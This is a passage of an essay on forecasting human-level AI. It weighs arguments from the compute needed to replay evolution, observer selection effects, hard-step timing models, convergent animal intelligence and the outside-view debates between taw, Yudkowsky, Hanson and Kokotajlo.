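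Developers usually describe a training run by its total number of operations, not its speed. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a one-year replay would take between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, or at least 3 × 10⁴¹ with the correction. OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). The article describes this as an estimate because the large AI companies don't publish the details. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the same figure to the *New York Times*.

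A rough check supports the total of 10²⁷ operations. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training used 100,000 processors for 90 to 120 days. To reach that total, each processor would have to do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is realistic for a modern AI chip.

So even the lowest estimate for repeating evolution requires about 300 billion times more computation than Astra's training used. Using every AI chip in the world would not be enough either. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues put the number of chips at about 20 million in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. If they all ran at the same speed for a year, they would do about 6 × 10²⁹ operations, which is half a billion times too few.

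But Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run would reach the lowest estimate in 16 or 17 years. However, Internazionale reports that the energy needed to train the largest models is doubling every year. Infobae's figures imply that a run like Astra's draws roughly 0.3 gigawatts. If the doubling continued for 16 years, a single run would draw about 20,000 gigawatts, roughly as much power as humanity now uses from all energy sources.

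Engineers could avoid much of this work, because evolution was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence. Intelligence wasn't its goal, and much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites. A bigger brain also needs more food and takes longer to mature, so a cleverer animal could easily leave fewer descendants. In species where most animals die young, an ability to learn has little time to become useful. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept occurring. Engineers could select for intelligence alone, avoid changes that never work, and gradually make the tests harder. They could also judge an artificial brain from a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

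Shulman and Bostrom say that these savings could amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all anyone knows. The range makes an enormous difference to the total number of operations:

| Orders of magnitude saved | From their lowest estimate | From their highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| 5 | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

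The smallest number in the table can't be right, because a good laptop could perform that many operations in about a minute, and someone would have evolved a mind by now. The other entries range from less computation than Astra's training used to more than anyone could ever pay for. The estimate may also leave out some of the computation needed. The artificial animals need an environment, and simulating the physics of a realistic one in full detail would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom think that a simple artificial world, designed to reward reasoning, would probably work better. But they doubt that savings could reduce the total computation enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed, so the case for AI has to rest instead on how difficult the problem is.

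### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

Suppose a reporter wants to know how easy it is to win the lottery, and interviews only winners. Everyone she interviews will have won whether one ticket in ten wins or one in ten million, so the interviews can't help her estimate the odds.

People asking how easily intelligence evolves are in a similar position. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Human-level intelligence may develop on most planets that have life, because a smooth series of small improvements leads from the first nerve cells to a human brain. Or it may need such luck that it develops on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. *Observer selection effects* similarly concludes that every intelligent species would have a long list of lucky coincidences behind it, so our existence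 doesn't tell us whether intelligence is common.

This observation selection effect is much more serious than the one in Sempere's objection to Davidson, which only moved a probability from 41% to 44%. If the chance of finding that evolution succeeded is 100% under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the success that Moravec and Chalmers base their argument on is not evidence for either hypothesis.

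Philosophers disagree about whether that is the right way to reason. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts each in a separate room, numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. A woman wakes in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then learns that her room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

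Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers in her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among. Before she learns about her room, heads and tails are equally likely. Her chance of being in the first ten rooms is 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, so learning that she is in one of those rooms raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

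Under the self-indication assumption, she should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. As soon as she wakes, she should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails would produce a hundred times as many people. Learning that her room is one of the first ten then favours heads by a hundred to one. The two effects cancel, so she ends up giving heads and tails a probability of 50% each.

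The same difference appears when the question is how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. A universe with a billion living planets has 100 million civilisations if intelligence develops on one planet in ten, but only a thousand if it develops on one in a million. Under self-sampling, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, finding that evolution succeeded is not evidence for either hypothesis, because everyone in either universe finds the same thing. Under self-indication, the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily is 100,000 times as likely, because it implies 100,000 times as many civilisations. With Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the factor is about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

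(Self-sampling is neutral here only if the universe is big enough to contain observers on both hypotheses. The visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so if nothing lay beyond it and the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there would almost certainly be nobody to wonder about it. The existence of anyone at all would then be strong evidence against odds that bad.)

For people who accept self-indication, it seems to strongly support the evolutionary argument. It rules out extreme difficulty almost whatever the fossils show. Even if the other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who reasons this way should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. But self-indication doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few observers would find that it had taken billions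 of years on their planet. If it were very common, aliens might already have settled the Earth, or at least become visible.

Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the rule. The rule also has other strange results. Anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain that there are. A slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation can become near certainty, because an advanced civilisation might simulate far more people than have ever lived outside a simulation.

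Self-sampling avoids these results, but nobody has settled which observers belong in the reference class. If the woman counts only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, learning about her room no longer favours heads, and she stays at 50%. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the rules. They ask what someone who uses self-sampling can learn from the history of life, because for that person the answer depends on the evidence.

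### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Evolution also produced traits that observers don't need in order to exist, such as sonar in bats, which is Shulman's example. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, observers would expect to find themselves on a planet without it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that sonar exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

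Intelligence in animals outside the human family tree is evidence of the same kind. Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lines of descent independently evolve a similar ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories, use tools and communicate by sight. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a fishbowl sealed with a cork. The octopus goes back and forth between the bowl and its lair for a long time, then wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork and pulls.

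Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants and humans split more recently, about 100 million years ago. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and recognise themselves in mirrors. Patton, in *Scientific American Mind*, adds bony fishes and, separately, sharks and rays to the list of groups that evolved complex brains independently.

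The evidence from birds has become stronger since Shulman and Bostrom wrote. Mind Matters (2025), a site sympathetic to intelligent design, quotes a report on studies published in *Science* in February 2025. According to the report, the studies are the best evidence yet that birds and mammals separately evolved surprisingly similar brain circuits behind intelligence. AI Impacts compares birds with primates and tentatively suggests that if differently organised brains perform about equally well, workable designs may evolve fairly easily in any animal with enough neurons and enough energy to run them.

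Crows and octopuses count against the idea that memory, learning and tool use were the great obstacle to evolving intelligence. Evolution produced both animals separately from a worm, so it probably didn't need extraordinary luck for either. Shulman and Bostrom say this rules out particular ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, which lowers the total probability that it was hard.

Luck may still have played a large part. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, a worm, and nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have been extremely hard to produce. Something in that worm's nervous system may also have made it unusually easy to enlarge into a clever brain. Eyes, similarly, evolved in many groups, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor of those groups already had.

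Crows, elephants and people also evolved in shared surroundings. If large brains only became worthwhile after an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, the intelligence of all three depended on the same accident. This sort of luck matters less to engineers, who don't need an asteroid to make intelligence worth building. If evolution was lucky to produce neurons, that would matter more, because the artificial neurons in computers are crude imitations and may lack something important.

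There is also a gap between a crow's intelligence and a person's. A chess program beats every human at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general intelligence by making it bigger, and an octopus's brain may have a similar limit. No other living animal has reached the human level, so convergence provides no evidence about how hard this last stage was. But the lack of a second such species isn't strong evidence that the stage was hard. People have driven many species to extinction and taken over the role of the tool-using animal, and every other kind of human has died out. If the first species to reach the human level usually prevents a second from doing so, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where the last stage is easy.

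Shulman is left with three explanations of why clever animals evolved in several lineages but only one species builds computers. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm. The step from animals like crows and chimpanzees to humans may have needed great luck. Or the luck may have come much earlier, when an ancestor acquired a nervous system that happened to be easy to extend.

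### The timing of hard steps

The timing of evolution provides another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Intelligence therefore appeared about four fifths of the way through the available time.

The physicist Brandon Carter took this as a sign that intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and before looking at the evidence, a million years or 10³⁰ years seems as reasonable as a few billion. If the typical time were much shorter than the life of a planet, people would probably have appeared much earlier. If the two were about the same, that would be a coincidence. The remaining possibility is that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet lasts, and that the Earth was lucky.

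The argument depends heavily on taking such a wide range of times seriously, and Shulman and Bostrom treat its conclusion as provisional. But Carter's approach also limits how much luck there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson explains why by imagining people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. We hear only about those who succeed. Without a time limit, the three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical success, they might take about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Anyone who was much slower at any of them ran out of time, so among the successes a very hard lock takes about as long as a moderately hard one.

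A step in evolution counts as hard here if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If each hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, the probability of completing *n* of them in order within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. So among planets that complete them all before the time limit *T*, the share that had already done so by time *t* is roughly (*t*/*T*)ⁿ.

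For the Earth, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have finished at least as early as we did. The share falls to 51% with three hard steps, 21% with seven, about 1% with twenty, and less than one in a billion with a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably no more than about seven hard steps. A long series of lucky accidents is therefore very unlikely to have sped up the whole history of the brain.

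The formula can limit only the number of steps, because the difficulty of each step cancels out. A step that usually takes a trillion years fits the record as well as one that usually takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years. The limit depends on how long the Earth would have stayed habitable. If some other disaster would have ended complex life in 100 million years, seventy hard steps would fit the record as well as seven do now.

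The same model suggests that more than one hard step is unlikely to lie between chimpanzees and humans. Successful planets complete hard steps at scattered times throughout their history, and humans separated from chimpanzees only about six million years ago. Even with seven hard steps in total, the chance that two fell within those six million years is under 1%. AI developers don't have to solve earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of multicellular animals. But one hard step may still separate chimpanzees from humans. In that case, Shulman notes, the jump from chimpanzee-level to human-level machine intelligence might come with little warning, if engineers could make it at all.

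### Later work and the success of training

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a later online essay, develops that possibility. It describes a mind as two connected modules. Ordinary selection can improve the easy module bit by bit, but no gradual path leads to the hard module, which contains most of the complexity. In this account, animals first had a rough substitute for the hard module that worked only in a narrow range of situations. The hard module then appeared purely by chance and took the substitute's place beside an early version of the easy module, and natural selection continued from there. If this is what happened, engineers could match everything that chimpanzees do and still be no closer to the hard module.

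The selection effect also matters for forecasts that use the computation needed to replay the brain's evolution as a benchmark, as one of Davidson's checks did. If intelligence develops on only one living planet in a million, a faithful replay of the Earth's history would usually fail to produce it. Engineers would have to run about a million replays, multiplying an already enormous amount of computation by a million. But they only need to do this if they search as blindly as evolution did. If the lucky step was the neuron, for example, they can study neurons and imitate them.

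Engineers used gradient descent, which isn't exactly what either version of the argument described. They didn't replay evolution, or work out how intelligence works and then design it, though evolution still had some influence. Roose's *The Essay That Started the AI Race* describes a document that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote for his colleagues around 2017. Amodei had seen speech-recognition systems improve as they grew, and he knew that animals with bigger brains are usually cleverer, other things being equal. He argued that the way to get intelligent behaviour was to train "a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity". This hint about method, taken from animals, doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was.

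The method's success supplies some of what the argument from problem difficulty was missing. Shulman and Bostrom said that confidence in engineers would need support from outside biology, and systems such as Astra provide it. They also said the difficulty of the problem depends on how far small improvements lead towards intelligence. Gradient descent works only by small improvements. If workable designs were so rare that no gradual path led near them, networks trained this way would probably have stopped improving at about the level of a good spelling checker. Instead, they write software and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and they are still getting better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in November, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted.

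This evidence also isn't subject to the selection effect. People were bound to find that evolution had produced intelligence, because otherwise they wouldn't have been there to look. But they would have been here even if every neural network had failed, so their existence didn't guarantee they would find that gradient descent produces programs that can do mathematics.

It makes the evolutionary argument less important, though, for the reason Shulman and Bostrom gave. The more engineers succeed by their own methods, the less anyone needs to infer from what evolution did. The enormous amount of computation needed to repeat evolution is also no longer much of an objection to forecasts of human-level AI, because no leading company plans to build AI that way. A training run of 10²⁷ operations has already produced broad abilities with less than a hundred-billionth of the lowest estimate for repeating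 evolution.

But that comparison overstates the engineers' achievement, because they started with human writing, which evolution didn't have. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* reports that the largest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, mostly text that people had already written. If there was a hard step between chimpanzees and people, all of that text was written after it. So there may be a smooth path to intelligence for a program that can learn from human writing but not for one that starts from nothing. This would weaken the evolutionary argument as a general claim about how hard intelligence is to find. It would be much less of an obstacle to engineers, who can copy the results of a lucky accident without waiting for another.

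Engineers have less to copy when it comes to movement. Animals have been moving for hundreds of millions of years without leaving a record of how they do it. Moravec noticed in the 1970s that the things people do most naturally, such as seeing and hearing, were the hardest to automate. There is no large public collection of recordings from which a robot could learn to fold shirts or pour water, so people often have to guide a robot's arms through a task while a computer records it.

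## Which past events should the prediction be compared with?

People who argue from brains, from evolution or from seventy years of failed attempts all compare human-level AI with something that has already happened. Psychologists have tested one way of making such comparisons, called the outside view, in which a forecaster sets aside the details of a case and asks how similar cases turned out. A forecaster who takes the inside view instead works from details such as the plan, the people and the steps that remain. People who doubt predictions about AI often appeal to the outside view because it led to better forecasts in several experiments, though these were mostly about students' homework.

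### Late essays

*Planning Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. Researchers also asked when they had finished similar work in the past, and the students said one day before the deadline. They would have predicted correctly if they had relied on that experience.

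In another experiment, people who planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Yudkowsky credits this experiment to *Inside the Planning Fallacy*, by the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even though most similar projects have run late.

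The same three psychologists had measured the effect in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked when each would hand it in. They then asked other students about shorter tasks, including chores such as mending a bicycle:

| Task | Average days expected | Average days taken | Finished by the date they gave |
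|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Other academic work | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Chores and other non-academic tasks | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School projects, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |

The averages leave out people who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, so the real delays were longer. The thesis students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

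Part of the reason is that the students rarely thought about their own past work. Among those who thought aloud, about 74% of thoughts were about the future, mostly their plans, and only 7% were about their past work. In a further experiment, the researchers told some students to connect their past experience with the prediction, and those students no longer showed the optimistic bias. *Backward planning* lists later studies that found people underestimated the time they needed for many personal, academic and work tasks.

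These results justify using the record to correct people's own estimates, but not to ignore those estimates. The thesis students' guesses were too early, but students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between expected and actual times. A supervisor would therefore do badly to give every student the same date. Since the theses took about 1.6 times as long as expected, she could multiply each student's guess by 1.6, so that a student who promised 20 days would get 32.

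People who judge from outside can also be wrong. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when somebody else would finish, the observers made more use of past experience but erred in the other direction, overestimating how long the work would take.

The experiments also measured only how late people were. Nobody doubted that a student could write a thesis, and 33 of the 37 had handed one in by the time the records stopped. So the studies support using the outside view to predict when people will finish a familiar task, but provide much less support for using it to decide whether anyone can do something new. Yudkowsky recommended the method for personal planning and some small projects, provided that the past projects were broadly similar, and said it wouldn't work for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport". Buehler and colleagues had also suggested that one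 reason people neglect their own past is that the earlier tasks may seem too different from one another to compare.

### A class with no successes

In January 2010, a writer called taw used the outside view to argue against predictions of superhuman AI on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members took such predictions seriously. taw had already discussed the method there in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009). taw now argued that belief in the singularity belongs with all the other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that none of those has ever come true. taw also compared it with predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having, and put their success rate only slightly above zero. taw admitted that the right class can be hard to find, but thought that even then the method was far more reliable than guessing from the details, and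 invited readers to name a convincing class in which superhuman AI came out as likely.

Several readers disputed the figure of zero, pointing out that the Industrial Revolution did bring a new world and that some of the people who made their fortunes from it knew what was happening. Yudkowsky replied that taw's own scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and that those beliefs had never been right either. Another reader pointed out a flaw in that reply. The world always changes, but this shows only that some change is coming, and any particular change may still be unlikely.

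Yudkowsky then summed up taw's position as the rule that, on average, "nothing ever happens for the first time", and asked how experiments on Christmas shopping could support it. The summary was a little unfair to taw, who had compared predictions with other predictions and hadn't said that new things never happen. But it fairly describes the objection from lack of precedent when people leave out its "unless" clause.

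One of taw's defenders offered better evidence that the method works over decades. People feared in the 1890s that coal would run out, and in the 1960s that food would. The details looked alarming in both cases, but someone who ignored them and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected the economy to keep growing by 2 or 3% a year. Yudkowsky replied that the defender might have picked these cases because things had turned out the same way as before. The defender then narrowed the claim, saying that someone who takes the outside view can accept that unprecedented things happen, but not that they change the long-run trends. This is a serious argument against predictions that AI will transform the economy, but not against predictions that engineers will build human-level AI, since they might do so without changing the trend.

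taw's main class has a similar limitation. Someone can expect human-level AI without expecting a new world to follow, just as someone can expect a cure for a disease without expecting heaven on earth. The more a prediction resembles a prophecy, the better taw's class fits it.

### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer the following month in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He describes a forecaster who knows that a student, like many others, planned to finish eight to ten days early but finished only one or two days early. She has good reason to think that roughly the same forces, whatever they are, caused each delay. He compares her next prediction to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls.

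So his test for a comparison is that the past cases should differ from the new case no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces should affect all of them. Essays pass this test easily, but self-improving AI fails it because the cases people compare it with differ enormously from it and from each other.

He calls what happens instead "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one that suits it better. He would group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, which suggests that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look ridiculous. He doesn't ask anyone to accept this class. He thinks the right class would seem obvious only once people knew the result. If AI took off suddenly, they would say it had resembled the origin of life, and if nothing happened, they would say it had resembled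 the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

In the discussion of taw's post, a reader asked why reference classes ever work. The suggested answer was that when forecasters sort cases by features they can see, they also sort them by hidden features that determine what happens. Late essays, for example, probably share hidden causes such as procrastination and other deadlines. Prophecies of a new world, the class taw used, may share a cause in the prophets, who hoped for it or feared it too much to judge well. If AI enthusiasts have the same weakness, their confidence should count for less. But the failed prophecies weren't about computers, so they aren't evidence about what computers can do.

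Some people doubt that any formal rule can choose the reference class. *Assessment of Strategies for Evaluating Extreme Risks* (Franklin and Sisson, 2007) treats human intuition as clearly better than formal methods at this choice. Franklin and Sisson would use statistics to make up for the known weaknesses of intuition but make the final choice by intuition. This may be good advice, but it is a problem for taw's argument. People turn to the outside view because they distrust their intuitions about an exciting case, and if they have to choose the class by intuition, their excitement or distaste can affect that choice too.

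### Hanson's jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson had used the outside view to reach almost the opposite conclusion from taw's. In a post of June 2008 he compared AI with the few occasions on which growth had suddenly become much faster. Yudkowsky quotes these figures:

| What grew | When it began | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
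| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| The industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now |

According to Yudkowsky, Hanson extrapolated to a next era in which the economy would double every one or two weeks. The figures in the table suggest a little slower growth. Growth became about 150 times faster with humans, 270 times faster with farming and 57 times faster with industry, counting industry at its present speed. Dividing the present doubling time of fifteen years by those factors gives between three weeks and three months. Hanson's outside view therefore makes a new world look like the next in a series of accelerations, while taw's makes belief in one look like a superstition.

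Hanson expected people to answer that AI was a special case, and warned that such answers are usually excuses, since detailed arguments let people show off what they know. Yudkowsky objected more to this warning than to Hanson's numbers. In his view, the homework studies show that students should look at their record instead of arguing, but they don't show that three jumps in growth are the only evidence anyone should consider about AI.

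Hanson replied that this was unfair, because he had kept discussing Yudkowsky's arguments at length since that post. He also described the disagreement differently, saying that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and differ in the concepts they use. Outside views use concepts close to the surface, such as population or economic output, which people have found useful on many other questions. Inside views use deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He therefore asked Yudkowsky to consider how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for other people who tried to make predictions with them.

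This demand is fair because a causal story can also fit any conclusion. Yudkowsky says he prefers to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. His example is that some AI will eventually improve itself explosively without needing the rest of the economy. This prediction is vague about the date, but it makes strong claims about how fast the AI will improve and how little it will depend on the economy.

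But Hanson's own concepts have a shorter record than he suggests in his defence. Economists have long measured output and have often predicted its growth fairly well over a few years, but nobody has used earlier jumps in growth to predict a later one and then seen whether it happened. The rows of the table also measure different things, since a doubling of brain size is a different kind of event from a doubling of the economy.

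The two also disagreed about how to predict a meeting with aliens. Hanson thought the obvious way was to look at earlier meetings between peoples who had been strangers. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead extrapolate from the way contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and predict extremely peaceful aliens. He suspected that in such cases people search for a class of past events that supports what they already believe, then present that belief as if they had derived it from the class.

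Another participant thought the labels were misleading. On this account, the inside view is ordinary reasoning from all the evidence, and the outside view is the same reasoning with some evidence deliberately left out to compensate for known faults in human judgement. This helps only when people handle the omitted evidence so badly that they do better without it. Buehler and colleagues showed that this happens with students' plans, but nobody has shown that it happens with the evidence about AI.

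### Observers who had never seen a mind

Yudkowsky had already given an imaginary example in which the outside view fails badly. In the dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers who know evolution well have watched the universe up to the appearance of human beings, but have never seen an intelligence, not even their own. They argue about what humans, with their brains and their new language, might be able to do.

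The Believer thinks that brains will design complicated machines in thousands or even hundreds of years, while evolution needs hundreds of thousands. The Skeptic says there is no evidence for this. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing such machines, and the best that humans have made is a hand axe, which is far less impressive than a dividing cell. He also asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the molecular machinery that cells use to make proteins. The Believer can only answer that brains will think of a way. When the Believer explains that brains can judge a design without testing it millions of times, the Skeptic asks whether this would require clairvoyance or precognition.

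The Believer's one precedent is the first molecule that copied itself, which would also have seemed like magic to anyone who had seen only what came before. His boldest prediction is that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years, and car makers now do far better than that.

Everything the Skeptic says about the past is true, but he goes wrong by using the speed of evolution to predict the speed of a different process. Human-level AI might likewise come from a process for which the existing record is a poor guide.

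A reader asked how this was anything more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky replied, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said elsewhere in the discussion that he had chosen the analogy using knowledge that the analogy doesn't contain. He wanted to remind people how absurd human intelligence would once have sounded, to counter the habit of rejecting ideas because they sound absurd. Another commenter called the dialogue a brilliant parable about possibility, but said it has no bearing on probability.

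The commenter was right, because the dialogue includes only a surprise that happened. Someone could write another in which the Believer expects great things of beetles, which are numerous and varied and were on Earth long before humans. The Skeptic could use nearly the same words, and this time he would be right. To estimate how likely a surprising prediction is to come true, we would need to know how many such Believers had been wrong, and nobody has kept count.

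One commenter noted that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the improvements in human brains, because genes don't pass between species, whereas people can copy each other's inventions. If AI developers can also copy each other, the rise of humans is a poor guide to whether one AI system would leave all the others behind. Whether the comparison holds depends on how improvements spread, which we can't learn from the fact that both events are "firsts".

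### One prediction in three classes

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that engineers will build human-level AI within the next 25 years, using only the record of similar cases. Her estimate will depend on which cases she counts as similar, and she can't decide which ones to count.

She begins with taw's class because people have often expected a new world and deceived themselves. Suppose she lists a hundred such predictions, all of which failed. The rule of succession then gives the next one a chance of 1/102, or about 1%. If she decides that three of the hundred should count as successes because they foresaw industrial society, the chance rises to 4/102, or about 4%.

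Next she tries Hanson's class, because a machine that could do nearly all cognitive work might well speed up the economy. On the figures in his table, the eras of animal brains, hunters and farmers lasted about 16, 9 and 7.5 doublings. The industrial era has lasted about 9 so far, if its doubling time fell steadily from 58 years to 15. That makes three jumps in roughly 42 doublings, or about 7% per doubling. The next 25 years contain about 1.7 doublings at the present rate, so the chance of another jump is about 11%. (She has to assume that human-level AI would cause the jump, and that it can't arrive without one.)

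She could also have counted in years. Three jumps in 550 million years give a chance of about one in seven million of another in the next 25 years. This uses the same past events and changes only how she measures the time between them.

Her last class is hard tests that people wrote for AI. Human-level AI would have to pass nearly all such tests, so the class is at least as relevant as the others. She lists the three ARC tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If she accepts OpenAI's claim about FrontierMath and counts Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 as a pass, machines have passed all four, each within ten years of its publication. The rule of succession then gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%. But people tend to write tests with definite answers, and she has left out things that machines still do badly, such as open-ended research and folding shirts. Adding those two as failures lowers the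 probability to 5/8, or about 63%.

So human-level AI has a chance of about 1%, 11% or 83%, depending on the class of past events used. By comparison, the actuary in the earlier example lowered the estimate only from 50% to 41% because of the empty record. Anyone who presents one of the first three figures as "the outside view" has already used judgement to make the most important decision, which is the choice of class.

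She might average the three, which gives about 32%. But if she had thought of two more kinds of failed prophecy, the average would have fallen to about 19%, without her learning anything about AI. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a commenter recommended instead using only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. This works well for insurers, who still have thousands of drivers left after they combine age, city and type of car. But the forecaster would have no cases left, because no past prediction of a new world was also a jump in growth and a test for AI.

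### Kokotajlo's proposal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who makes forecasts about AI, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the term. He had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but he changed his mind after noticing how many different things they did in its name. Someone had told him that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many takeoffs to look at.

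The term "outside view" originally meant forecasting from the statistics of a class of similar cases, called a reference class. Kokotajlo found people also using it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or to the crowd, adjusting a guess to correct for a supposed bias, and starting from a low probability based on intuition. Some used it to mean that an idea sounded too much like science fiction. He also found that some people called one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive an outside view, while others called it an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

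He says that each of these methods is appropriate in some situations. But reference classes have a good reputation because of experiments, and he complains that the other methods benefit from it only because they share the name "outside view". Someone who says "on the outside view, human-level AI is unlikely" may have a set of data or only a feeling that the idea is weird, and listeners can't tell which, so he asks people to name the method instead. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on very few cases and weaker similarities. By that standard, Hanson's comparison with jumps in growth is an analogy.

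One reviewer of the post agreed that people should say what they mean but thought a permanent ban went too far. People also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody proposes to drop those. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own proposal. Another reader kept using both terms because they mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. This difference is worth keeping, but it doesn't show which kind of reasoning to trust in a given case, which is what people usually want to know when they appeal to the outside view.

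The proposal's practical value is clearest when we apply it to the objection from lack of precedent. If someone says that no one has ever built an intelligence, so predictions of one deserve little belief, we can ask which method they are using. If they are using a reference class, they should be able to say what it contains, how many of its members succeeded, and why the same causes should govern the next case. If they mean that the idea sounds strange, they have the same reason for doubt that the Skeptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue had for doubting that humans would ever build machines.

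A class is informative when it contains many cases, when the new case resembles them about as closely as they resemble each other, and when there is reason to think the same causes decide the outcome. It also helps if the forecaster chose the class before seeing the estimate it would produce, and if small changes to its boundaries leave that estimate roughly the same. The thesis students meet these conditions. Prophecies of a new world are numerous, but they are connected to AI only through the psychology of the people who make them. The jumps in growth are too few. The tests are closer in subject, but adding just two failures lowered the estimate by twenty percentage points.

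Some parts of a prediction about AI may have good past events to compare with even if the whole prediction doesn't. Suppose a company has announced release dates for twenty earlier models and missed most of them by several months. When it announces a date for another model of the same kind, an outsider can reasonably add a few months. If it announces a date for the first human-level AI, its record is still a reason to expect delay, but an outsider can't use that record to estimate how long the delay will be, or whether the company can build such a system at all.

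## How have predictions of engineering firsts turned out?

No prediction of when human-level AI will first be built has yet come true, so any track record has to come from other engineering firsts. Writers on AI most often cite the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction, which both arrived soon after eminent people had doubted them. The two cases also show how much difference an existence proof makes, since everyone had seen birds fly but nobody in the 1930s knew of a nuclear chain reaction anywhere.

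### Flight

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large in every dimension. The larger machine weighs eight times as much (2³) but has only four times the wing area (2²), so each square metre of wing must carry twice the load. He concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry a man.

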